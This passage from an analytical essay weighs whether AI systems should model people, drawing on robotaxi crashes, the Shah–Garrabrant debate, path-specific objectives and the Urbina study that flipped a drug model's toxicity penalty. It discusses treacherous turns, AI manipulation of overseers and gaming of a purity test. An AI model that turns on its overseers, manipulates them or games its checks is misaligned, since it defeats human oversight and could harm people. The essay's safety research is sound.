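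According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Jaywalking was common enough to design for. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained the operators to look out for them. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere and would keep an object's history when its classification changed. In a simulation of the same situation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

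The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran her over and stopped. The taxi then pulled forward with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and later filed it with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

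The taxi made a different error from Uber's car. Its software misjudged the pedestrian's position. It had also lost track of her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference, because after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Just before the impact, the car's body hid all of her but a raised leg from its laser sensors. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over to the edge of the road. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map concealed this. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them.

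The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argued that the taxi behaved as though it had forgotten that a pedestrian had just been hit a few feet away. He also thought it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, while Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable. They disagree less about the dragging. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known the taxi had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its own investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which reports that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and stated that the updated software would have kept the taxi still.

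Both cars belong roughly in the lower left of the table. Neither accident required hostility or indifference towards people. The designers wanted the cars to avoid people, and the software would have acted differently if it had represented the person correctly. In Tempe it did not represent the possibility that someone would cross there, and in San Francisco it did not represent the fact that someone was under the car.

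But we can't infer from these cases how often a far more capable blind system would hurt people. Both cars had software for detecting pedestrians, so neither was blind, and both accidents had other causes, including the braking delay and the map error. Two accidents also aren't enough to estimate a rate. Among 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians, NHTSA counted five collisions, three of which caused injuries.

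The cases may also exaggerate the importance of knowing about people. A system that was very good at tracking solid objects could have stopped for the woman in Tempe without knowing she was a person. More capability would help a blind system avoid such collisions, but it would help much less with harms that don't look like collisions. For example, a new solvent might slowly damage the liver, and the system couldn't learn from the solvent's physics that the liver should be protected.

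### Can people supply what the system lacks?

Defenders of blind systems can reply that the system doesn't need to know what hurts people, because people already know and designers can write that knowledge into constraints, as the engineers did with the minimum-air rule. This works well where the dangers are familiar and someone can express them as physical quantities. For example, whoever sets a limit on the temperature of a tap or the voltage of a fence needs to understand human bodies well, but the machine can apply the limit without that understanding.

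It is hard for designers to think of every way a plan might hurt someone. If they had a 95% chance of thinking of each of 20 ways, and their lapses were independent, they would think of all 20 only 36% of the time. They may also dismiss a danger they have thought of. Koopman notes that Cruise staff called a scenario like the one in San Francisco "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", although it had just happened. Some constraints are also impossible to state without mentioning people. A rule that a car must never move while someone is underneath it is useless unless the car can tell that someone is there.

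Another reply is that people can review what the system proposes. Review is more promising for a blind system than for most others, because the system has not learned what its reviewers like. But without a model of people, it can't point out which features of a design might affect them, so a reviewer who has never heard of a danger will approve the design.

Review also needs time and attention. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator could probably have avoided the pedestrian or at least hit her less hard. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Attention would not have been enough in San Francisco, where Cruise's remote staff connected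 to the taxi within five seconds, but the taxi had begun to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman recommended that a car wait for remote staff after a collision. A system that only produces designs can always wait, so review protects people much better from its mistakes than from those of a system that acts by itself.

A more ambitious reply is to penalise side effects in general, meaning any change the system makes to the world compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The penalty would not need to mention people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant noted that such penalties make most sense for systems acting directly in the world, which are likely to need human models anyway. The ventilation controller shows the appeal. If the fan normally runs at 10 and the controller is penalised 3 for every unit by which it departs from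 that, the total it minimises is 10 + 2f + 3(10 − f), or 40 − f. It therefore leaves the fan at 10, without having been told that people breathe.

But suppose wildfire smoke fills the street and the people inside need the fan off. Turning it off still carries the same penalty of 30 as when the outside air was clean, so the controller keeps pumping in smoke. The penalty depends only on how much the controller changes, so it is the same for harmful and welcome changes of equal size. Lowering the penalty enough to let the controller shut out the smoke would also let it shut off clean air on an ordinary day. A penalty heavy enough to prevent every disaster might also prevent most of what makes a powerful system worth building, since curing a disease changes the world at least as much as spreading one. The measure Richens and colleagues proposed also compares an action with a default, but it counts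 only the changes that leave someone worse off, and to calculate those the system needs some information about what is good for people.

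## The case for accepting models of people and governing their use

In a reply to *Thoughts on Human Models*, Rohin Shah argued that a system can be very useful only if it knows a great deal about what people want, and that any system that knows this much already has a human model. He didn't dispute the dangers Kumar and Garrabrant had described, but he expected AI systems to have human models anyway and thought researchers should work out how to deal with them.

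### How much a useful system has to know

Shah starts from the very large set of things an AI system might do. Information about what people want rules some of them out, and one bit of information halves the set. If there are N possible behaviours to begin with, k bits leave

N / 2ᵏ.

Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, it takes 20 bits to single out one behaviour in about a million. A system with only 15 of those bits would still have to guess among 32 behaviours. Shah mentioned that a more formal version would use the entropy of a probability distribution over the behaviours, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to single one out.

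Suppose a bus company asks an AI to choose among a million timetables. The company can state the budget and the number of buses without describing anyone. The rest of the information the AI needs is about passengers, such as whether they would rather walk further or wait longer, and whether the last bus should leave after the hospital's late shift ends. A system that gets all of this right for a whole city knows its residents rather well, even if nobody deliberately gave it a model of people.

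The system also has to interpret the bits correctly. "People prefer plans that change little" is true, other things being equal, but it amounts to only a few bits. Shah worried that a side-effect penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would treat those few bits as decisive and stop the system from ever doing anything. The ventilation controller that kept pumping in smoke made a similar mistake. Shah was more hopeful about systems that infer preferences from how people have arranged the world. A footpath that bends around a flower bed suggests that people want the flowers left alone, which helps a system distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones.

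He concluded that withholding human models artificially limits what a system can do in many areas. He compared Apple's assistant Siri, which he believed was mostly a set of hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

The argument is weaker for tasks whose goal can be stated briefly and exactly. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a system told to win can find superb play by searching through a vast number of bad alternatives, so people need to supply only a few bits of information. Shah's ceiling is therefore lowest for tasks whose goal nobody can write down, which include most of what people want from an assistant.

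### Safe but not yet useful

Kumar and Garrabrant listed safety methods that seem to need no human model, including off switches, side-effect penalties and sandboxes. Shah replied that these methods seem not to need one only because they aim at safety and leave out usefulness. An off switch lets a nurse stop a surgical robot but doesn't help the robot perform surgery. A sandbox works even if the program inside it does nothing. To make the program useful, developers have to tell it what people value.

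He allowed one possible exception, a tool that works to an exact formal specification, such as a program that must prove a given theorem. He expected the usefulness of such tools to be limited too. In mathematics, at least, the limit has turned out to be very high, since most of the famous open problems can be stated exactly.

### What supervision teaches a system about its supervisors

In the 2021 conversation, Shah began by claiming that a system's task determines how much it learns about people, and that the training method hardly matters. He gave the example of iterated amplification, in which people break hard questions into easier ones and an AI learns from how they do it. He thought developers could use it to build a superb physics system that knew little about people.

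Garrabrant objected that the people in such a scheme also supervise the system, and that supervision draws on far more of what makes them human than the physics does. Shah agreed, arguing that nobody seems to have a neutral way to judge whether a line of reasoning was sound, so process feedback carries information about whoever gives it.

A chemist who marks a proposed drug synthesis as a pass or a fail gives the system at most one bit through this channel. If she marks each of its 30 steps, she gives up to 30 bits. Some of those bits are about chemistry, and others are about what she personally finds convincing.

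Shah pointed out that developers could close the channel by asking people to judge only results, or by replacing them with an automatic score. Debate between two AI systems would then become a contest much like self-play in Go. Neither he nor Garrabrant was enthusiastic about these versions, because they give up most of the supervision that made the schemes attractive. For example, a synthesis might score well because the AI has found a flaw in the purity test. The chemist could notice this if she read the steps, but if only the score counted, the AI would still be rewarded for it. A system that trains for long enough on results alone may end up reasoning in ways that nobody has examined.

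Shah preferred to accept the leak. He expected a supervised system to learn something about people and hoped that the supervision would be good enough to keep it from manipulating them. This supervision included training the system on cases designed to provoke bad behaviour, searching its internal concepts for signs of deception, and checking what it would have done in other circumstances. He also had some hope, with many caveats, that training usually teaches a system what its developers intended. Garrabrant's argument that no tool will separate honest from manipulative thinking about people directly challenges this hope.

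Companies already govern other dangerous knowledge without removing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. These controls limit what users can get out of the model, but they do much less to limit what it might do on its own initiative, which Shah's kind of supervision has to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The change doesn't refute Shah, but it does show that supervision is still some way from resolving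 this risk.

### Safer at first, more frightening later

Shah thought STEM-only AI was sometimes the more dangerous choice, but he considered it safer for a system somewhat more capable than people. He was thinking of a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers and then does so. To succeed, it has to predict what would make them suspicious and how they would try to stop it, which a system that has learned only physics and chemistry probably can't do.

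For systems far above human level, he was much more afraid of the STEM-only one. If it has goals, it may want more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the world outside its problems, including the people in it. An extremely capable system might learn about them very quickly and then carry out the turn. Its developers would have relied on an ignorance of people that it could overcome by itself. A system that had learned about people under supervision would understand them too, but its developers could at least hope that they had taught it to try to help.

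How quickly a system could catch up depends on evidence as well as intelligence. A system that sees only equations has little evidence about people, however fast it thinks. But a system meant to do valuable science will probably need laboratories, measurements and a way to report its results, and each of these brings it into closer contact with people.

Garrabrant didn't contest the claim. He said he didn't want anyone to rely on such a system forever, since human values have to get into the future at some point. Shah agreed that nobody needs the most intelligent system physically possible, said he was fine with postponing the problem, and partly withdrew the objection. Neither claimed to know how far above human level the protection would last.

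### Who would accept the loss?

Shah thought people could probably build AI without human models, but he doubted that this would help, because somebody else would build the more useful kind. He thought the world might avoid this by coordinating very strongly, or one group might get so far ahead that it could use its AI for a "pivotal act", a step decisive enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems.

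Under the second possibility, the group could take its time over safety after the pivotal act, so today's research on blind systems would matter mainly before it. A blind system would then have to help its owners take control of the world without considering how anybody would respond. The owners would have to think of the plan themselves and use the AI for some narrow advantage, such as a new technology. Shah found this hard to believe, though he admitted he was relying on intuition. When someone suggested in 2021 that a person who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used them to gain a strategic advantage, he replied that this seemed hard for anyone who wasn't already a major power. He would have bet against the whole approach, but not with 99% confidence.

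Paul Christiano had a similar doubt. In a comment on Yudkowsky's Arbital entry about the behaviorist genie, he wrote that people would accept "such a massive efficacy hit" only in the unlikely case that the world, or a group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated and all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed. He could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day, but he didn't think it deserved attention until researchers ran out of urgent things to think about.

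Garrabrant suggested in 2021 that safety researchers had pushed the field towards human models, and that without their influence it would simply have tried to solve problems. Shah answered that developers would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right.

### The record of systems trained with and without human data

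The early record was encouraging for blind systems. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. It then won all 100 games against an earlier version, which had started by studying human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. When Garrabrant wondered whether a system could do superhuman science without people, Shah said it almost certainly could and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures. AlphaFold depends on human work because it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, but those structures contain almost nothing about how people think.

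Shah still bet that no one would train a system this way to reason well about science in general. Such a system would have to discover how to reason for itself, while a system that learns from people can copy their reasoning.

Mathematical results from 2026 support his bet. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released millions of lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of a written paper. In December, OpenAI published an AI disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The proof checker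 accepted the disproof's central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

The evidence about training is clearest for Claude. Anthropic describes it as a large language model, so it learned first from human text. Claude also builds on what mathematicians have written. In August, an unreleased version improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, proving that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of a function lie where the hypothesis places them. The previous bound was 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) notes that this work drew on decades of earlier research. In physics, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes during testing.

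Mathematics should suit a blind system unusually well. Lean can check a proof without a human judge, so the reward need not contain any information about people. If systems that learned from human text lead even here, a blind system will probably struggle more in fields where checking is harder. But the record doesn't show that these systems lead because they model people. Human text also contains mathematics, and Claude's success may come entirely from that.

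A few researchers have trained provers without either. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) gave an agent three axioms of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "if" and "not", and a single rule of inference. The agent began by combining these at random. It kept every theorem it reached and trained itself to prove those theorems again. Over six rounds, it also added 38 of its discoveries to its tools, choosing general theorems that it still found hard to prove.

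The agent found tens of thousands of theorems, which covered nine (30%) of 30 textbook problems. OpenAI's GPT-5, a language model from 2025, solved about 23%. The comparison favours the agent, because GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem while the agent got credit for anything it found in its entire search. Ota and colleagues did not claim that their method was better in general, and they tested it in only one axiom system. Still, GPT-5 solved more of the problems when they gave it the agent's theorems to use, so the agent had discovered something useful without any human examples. These were textbook exercises, though, and far easier than an open problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

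Self-play with language models has also produced promising results in theorem proving. One model invents theorems and another tries to prove them. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, proved that under certain assumptions this can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. They also noted that in practice the inventing model tends to produce artificially complicated theorems of no fundamental importance, and they proposed favouring variety as a remedy. That tendency is roughly what we would expect from Shah's argument. A system can check a proof without any information about people, but it may need some to prove theorems that people care about.

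*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a puzzle solver that Case and Danger built without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public problems in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 each. AlexNot doesn't learn from human text, but its designers guided its search with principles from cognitive science, so its design contains some information about human thinking. They do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they scored higher, 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, by combining AlexNot with a neural network.

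Investors have nevertheless invested heavily in learning without human text. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, called this Europe's largest seed investment ever. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) describes the company as "anti-LLM" (opposed to large language models). Its backers are funding this method because they expect it to work better, not because they accept a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. If they are right, much of Christiano's objection no longer applies.

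Such a system might still learn to model people, however. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who founded the company Oak Lab in July 2026, wants an agent that learns only from its own actions, observations and rewards. In a talk covered by the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), he said a proper world model should be able to answer, for example, whether one would be happy after accepting a certain job. An agent that learned to answer such questions by interacting with people would have a model of people without having read any text. Sutton conceded that nobody can build his design yet and that general AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

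### Why Garrabrant still wanted work on both

Garrabrant agreed that the blind path would probably fail. But its main risk, alien reasoning, is a different kind of risk from manipulation. He was satisfied with neither path, so he wanted researchers to look for remedies on both. He also counted the uncertainty about the blind path in its favour, because further study might show that its risks were lower.

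Whether this is persuasive depends mostly on how good the other path looks. If the paths have independent chances a and b of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Shah guessed that the path with human models was more than a hundred times more likely to work than the path without them. Only that ratio comes from the conversation, and the percentages here are illustrative. If the chances are 50% and 0.5%, pursuing both paths raises the total chance of success only to 50.25%. If a pessimist instead puts them at 5% and 2%, pursuing both raises the total from 5% to 6.9%, an improvement of more than a third. Two people could therefore agree that the path without human models is unlikely to work and still disagree about whether to fund it. Shah traced the dispute to his greater optimism about AI safety in general, while Garrabrant thought it might stem from optimism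 about oversight in particular.

They agreed that developers should favour physics and engineering over sales and marketing. Shah accepted that selling rewards a system for modelling people, and that it might be better not to build systems for tasks so close to manipulation. He saw this as largely separate from technical research, since companies can choose safer tasks without first finding a way to keep models of people out of their systems.

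That choice was easier to picture when physics and marketing systems were separate products. Anthropic now promotes a single model for coding, finance and the sciences. A company that sells one model for everything can't favour physics by choosing what to build, so it would have to restrict what customers use the model for.

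## The case for withholding only part: bodies without minds, or knowledge without incentive

Developers have options besides withholding all knowledge of people from a system or letting it model them in full. They could give the system the knowledge it needs to avoid injuring people and withhold what it would need to manipulate them. Or they could leave all of this knowledge in place and train the system so that it gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

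In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that if modelling people is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. They thought developers should probably settle this before designing anything else. That would be good advice if every human model had the same mix of benefits and dangers, but the five kinds differ a great deal.

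### What each kind of knowledge prevents and what it makes possible

Knowledge of the people who train and check a system is the easiest to give up. It helps a little in interpreting instructions, since an engineer who says "clear the site" probably means the rubble and not the site office, and Yudkowsky's list of permitted models allowed that much. But knowing which mistakes its reviewers overlook does not help a system design a safer bridge, and mainly helps a bad design pass review.

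Withholding theory of mind has more serious drawbacks. An AI designer that can't represent what people notice and believe will cause some injuries like those that happen when a pharmacist confuses two bottles with similar labels, or when nurses mute an alarm because it goes off all day. Yet the ability to predict what someone will misread is also most of what a system needs to mislead her. People can fill much of the gap for an engineering system with tested rules about labels and alarms, but they probably can't for a system that talks to patients.

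Models of crowds prevent crushes. A system that designs a stadium needs to predict how fast 60,000 people can leave through the gates, and it can do this with counts from other stadiums. But a model can be harmful even if it contains nobody's beliefs. A trading program that predicts how investors as a group react to large orders can push the price of a share, and a news service can change its readers' tastes using only a table of what they click on.

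Knowledge of bodies looks like the safest kind to keep, because it prevents the injuries that a system without it would be most likely to cause. Drug companies already rely on it. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) describes models that detect early whether a compound is likely to damage the liver or heart. For one dangerous effect on the heart, they rank a harmful compound as riskier than a harmless one more than 90% of the time. According to *From Algorithms to Assets* (2026), machine learning has matched or beaten animal tests at predicting some kinds of toxicity.

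This knowledge can also serve the opposite purpose. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had software that designed new molecules and penalised any it predicted would be toxic. Then a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Fabio Urbina and colleagues turned the penalty into a reward. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons. They published the result in 2022 and withheld the details. The possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us", they wrote in the article, which Ekins reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The run needed only a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

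Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) points out that the study showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but did not establish how toxic the molecules actually are.

A good toxicity model is useful both for avoiding toxic molecules and for finding them. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate molecules are toxic, and the model flags 90 of those along with 990 harmless ones. A company that discards the flagged molecules keeps 8,920, of which 10 are toxic, or about 0.1%. Someone who keeps only the flagged ones has 1,080, of which 90 are toxic, or about 8%. Without the model, 1% of the candidates would be toxic for either of them. Any improvement in the model's accuracy helps both.

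The company's software had no theory of mind and could not have deceived anyone. So giving a system knowledge of human bodies but not minds may protect people from manipulation by the system, but it doesn't protect them from the system's users. It also doesn't protect them from the sign error Kumar and Garrabrant feared, which in this case would have had the same effect as Urbina's deliberate change. A system without knowledge of bodies would design some poisons by accident, but it couldn't search for them.

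*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) raises similar concerns about current models trained on biological data. For software that designs molecules, Ekins recommends restricting access, for instance through waiting lists and an interface that lets the owner control how people use the model. When the product is a medicine, this seems better than withholding knowledge of the body, because drug-design software with no information about the liver would be of little use.

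Preferences are the most awkward kind. An assistant that doesn't know what people want can't do much for them, or measure harm to them in the way Richens and colleagues proposed. But preferences change, and a system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health does this better than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a way of living that would have horrified her at the start.

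### Leaving the knowledge and removing the incentive

The alternative for a case like Alice's is to let the assistant know her preferences but give it no reason to change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a general method for this. The paper uses the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

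A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking to put into it, for example of the political opinions a news service should encourage. The designers may have a ranking in mind but doubt they can write it down correctly. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, since rewarding a trading program for moving a share price may amount to market manipulation. Sometimes the delicate state is the mechanism that computes the reward, so a system that tampered with it would also escape the penalty for tampering.

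Leaving preferences out of the reward doesn't solve the problem. A recommender that earns a reward only for clicks will get more of them from users with predictable tastes, so it gains by making their tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as an instrumental control incentive, which a system has over anything that it can use as a means to its reward. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the incentive requires a path

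action → X → reward.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so she has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but she has no incentive to control illness because her decision can't make anyone ill.

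One can check for the incentive numerically by calculating the reward the system would expect if X alone responded as though the system had chosen a different action. If the expected reward changes, X is a means to the reward. But this check depends on the diagram being right. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that if designers leave out an arrow that exists in reality, they can miss an incentive the system has.

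The path-specific objective removes the incentive by cutting the path in training. Let Z be the delicate state, a an action the system is considering, and ā a default action, such as recommending at random. Ordinary training scores the action by

E[U(a, Zₐ)],

where U is the total reward and Zₐ is the delicate state that would follow from the action. The path-specific objective scores it by

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

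which uses the delicate state that would have followed from the default. Everything else still responds to the action.

Suppose a recommender could show a month of cycling articles to a reader mildly interested in bikes. Ordinary training counts the clicks she would make after the articles had turned her into an enthusiast. The path-specific objective counts only the clicks she would make with the tastes she would have had without the articles. The system will still show her cycling if she already likes it, but it gets no reward for making her like it more.

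Designers have to estimate what those tastes would have been. The most principled way is to simulate how they would develop under a trusted default policy. A cruder way is to use a rule for how tastes usually change, and the crudest is to assume they stay the same. Once effects last beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine the score, so designers need a simulation or additional assumptions. They also need to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard if it consists of beliefs. The method therefore depends on somebody having a model of people, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to avoid building one.

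### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing by itself but clears the short way.

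An ordinary agent barges and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. By that scoring, the short way is worthless even after barging, so the agent takes the long way.

In the table below, the last column subtracts 11 for barging, to represent what the designers really care about. The agents never see that penalty. In the last row, the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step.

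| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Reward with barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, sometimes random | Takes the long way unless it barges by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The gap between the two figures in the last row implies that the agent knocks the person into the river in about one run in twenty. It then takes the short way because the path is clear. Farquhar and colleagues think designers would often want this, because the agent adapts to what has happened without having tried to cause it. It is still a chilling way to treat the person, whom the agent would have no reason to rescue even if the example allowed it.

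Here a penalty for barging would have worked just as well, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They intended their method for cases where nobody can write such a penalty, and they tested it on one of these cases, a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues had designed. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose the articles and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. From time to time, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful, which favours networks whose users have become predictable.

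Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They then changed how they picked the most successful networks, counting the clicks each would have earned if preferences had followed their default course. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating that course slowed the drift in preferences, and the simulated default policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

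But preferences still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, because users became more interested in anything they saw.

### When undirected influence does harm

That result is why Farquhar and colleagues added a third condition, stability. A delicate state is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling. Their method stops a system from looking for the right spots, but it doesn't help if the box falls apart when anyone picks it up.

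The simulated users were unstable in this sense, and a more accurate recommender made things worse because it showed them the same topics more often. As a simplification, suppose that each article about a topic closes 0.3% of the gap between a reader's present interest and total fascination. A system that picks at random among ten topics shows her favourite about 100 times in 1,000 articles, closing 26% of the gap. A perfectly accurate system shows it all 1,000 times and closes 95%, without either system needing an incentive to change her.

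This is a formal version of the objection to blind systems, except that a path-specific agent may foresee the harm perfectly and still ignore it, because its score does not include the harm.

This approach can fail badly in the ventilation example. Suppose the designers include headaches and illness in the controller's objective, so that it minimises 10 + 2f + ½(10 − f)² and sets the air supply, f, at 8. If they then declare the occupants' health a delicate state, with full ventilation as the default, the controller must score every setting as though the occupants were breathing the air they would get at 10. The last term, which was the controller's only incentive to supply air, becomes 0. The total is then 10 + 2f, so the controller shuts off the air.

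Health is therefore a poor candidate for this treatment, because designers can write a reasonable reward for it and careless influence harms it. Preferences are a better candidate if they are stable, but nobody knows how to prove that. A single bad case shows that a state is unstable, but after any number of good cases the next one could still be bad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, but they also warn that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to be content that would radicalise him. Political opinions have survived campaigns by other people, but that is weak evidence that they would withstand a system that chooses every article for every reader.

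Later work has made the guarantee more precise but has not extended it to side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram of the system contains a path from the agent's decision through that outcome to its reward. Cutting the path therefore rules out intention, in the paper's formal sense, but does not prevent accidents. Even this result depends on the diagram being reliable, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a recommender to argue that such diagrams are reliable only if the other parts of the system follow rules that don't adapt. Readers who learned how a recommender worked and changed their clicking to suit it would break this condition.

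Carroll and colleagues make the sharpest criticism of the method. They class it with objectives that judge each moment by the preferences a person would have had without the AI, and they illustrate the problem with a man named Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Without the AI, he would never pursue poetry and would go on wanting to. An assistant that scores its actions by those preferences will push him to become a poet. He becomes one and hates it. The assistant had no incentive to change his preferences, but it changed them anyway, and it will keep encouraging him to write because he would still want to be a poet if it had never intervened.

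Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in this way, and each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one permits an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the AI doing nothing, and in several of their examples no action meets that test. The examples are tiny and invented, so they prove that failures are possible but don't show how common they are. But Carroll and colleagues also conclude, against blindness, that refusing to model a system's influence on people's preferences does more harm than good, because most systems that deal with people will have such influence whether anyone intends it or not.

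*MONA* (2025) avoids the need for designers to decide what is delicate by training an agent to consider only the immediate step, while an overseer's approval supplies the foresight. The paper proves that such an agent has no control incentive over any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. But the agent still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, which it could do by influencing the overseer's judgement. Short horizons don't prevent every other kind of influence, either. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender that considers only the next click always chooses clickbait, although this makes users lose trust in it.

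A similar counterfactual can protect a language model's answers from user pressure. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activity towards what it would have reported without that pressure, while letting real evidence change the answer. This addresses influence in the other direction, from the person to the system. None of this work has tested path-specific objectives on real people, whose preferences are much harder to observe than those of ten simulated types.

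### A blind designer with a separate checker

Developers could also divide the work, so that a blind system produces designs and a separate system that models people checks them for harm. The designer has no model of the checker and can't aim at its weak spots, which preserves much of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted from an audit. But the checker has to recognise dangers that nobody has listed, which takes good models of bodies and sometimes of minds, and report them honestly, so developers would still need one trustworthy system that models people. It also has to withstand repeated attempts. If it misses a harmful design 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, engineers who keep submitting equally harmful revisions will more likely than not get one through by the fourteenth. Training the designer on the checker's verdicts would be riskier still, because it would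 gradually learn what the checker overlooks. Urbina's software already used a model's toxicity predictions to steer a generator, so reversing those predictions was enough to make it search for poisons. To keep the designer blind, developers would have to use the verdicts only to block bad designs, not to guide new ones, and people would have to work out what went wrong.

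## Whether knowledge of people can be kept out of a capable system

Pairing a designer system that lacks models of people with a separate checker works only as long as the designer doesn't develop such models. The same condition applies to every other plan for withholding them. Developers can choose a system's data and tasks, but they have much less control over what it infers from them.

### Why gaps tend to fill

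Yudkowsky used a basement to illustrate why epistemic exclusion is difficult. Suppose we want an AI that predicts everything very well except what is inside your basement. What happens there affects your electricity bill, the parcels that arrive at your door and the smell in the hall. The AI will predict these better if it tracks some quantity that rises and falls with the activity in the basement. Yudkowsky expected many simple attempts at exclusion to leave the AI with something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose.

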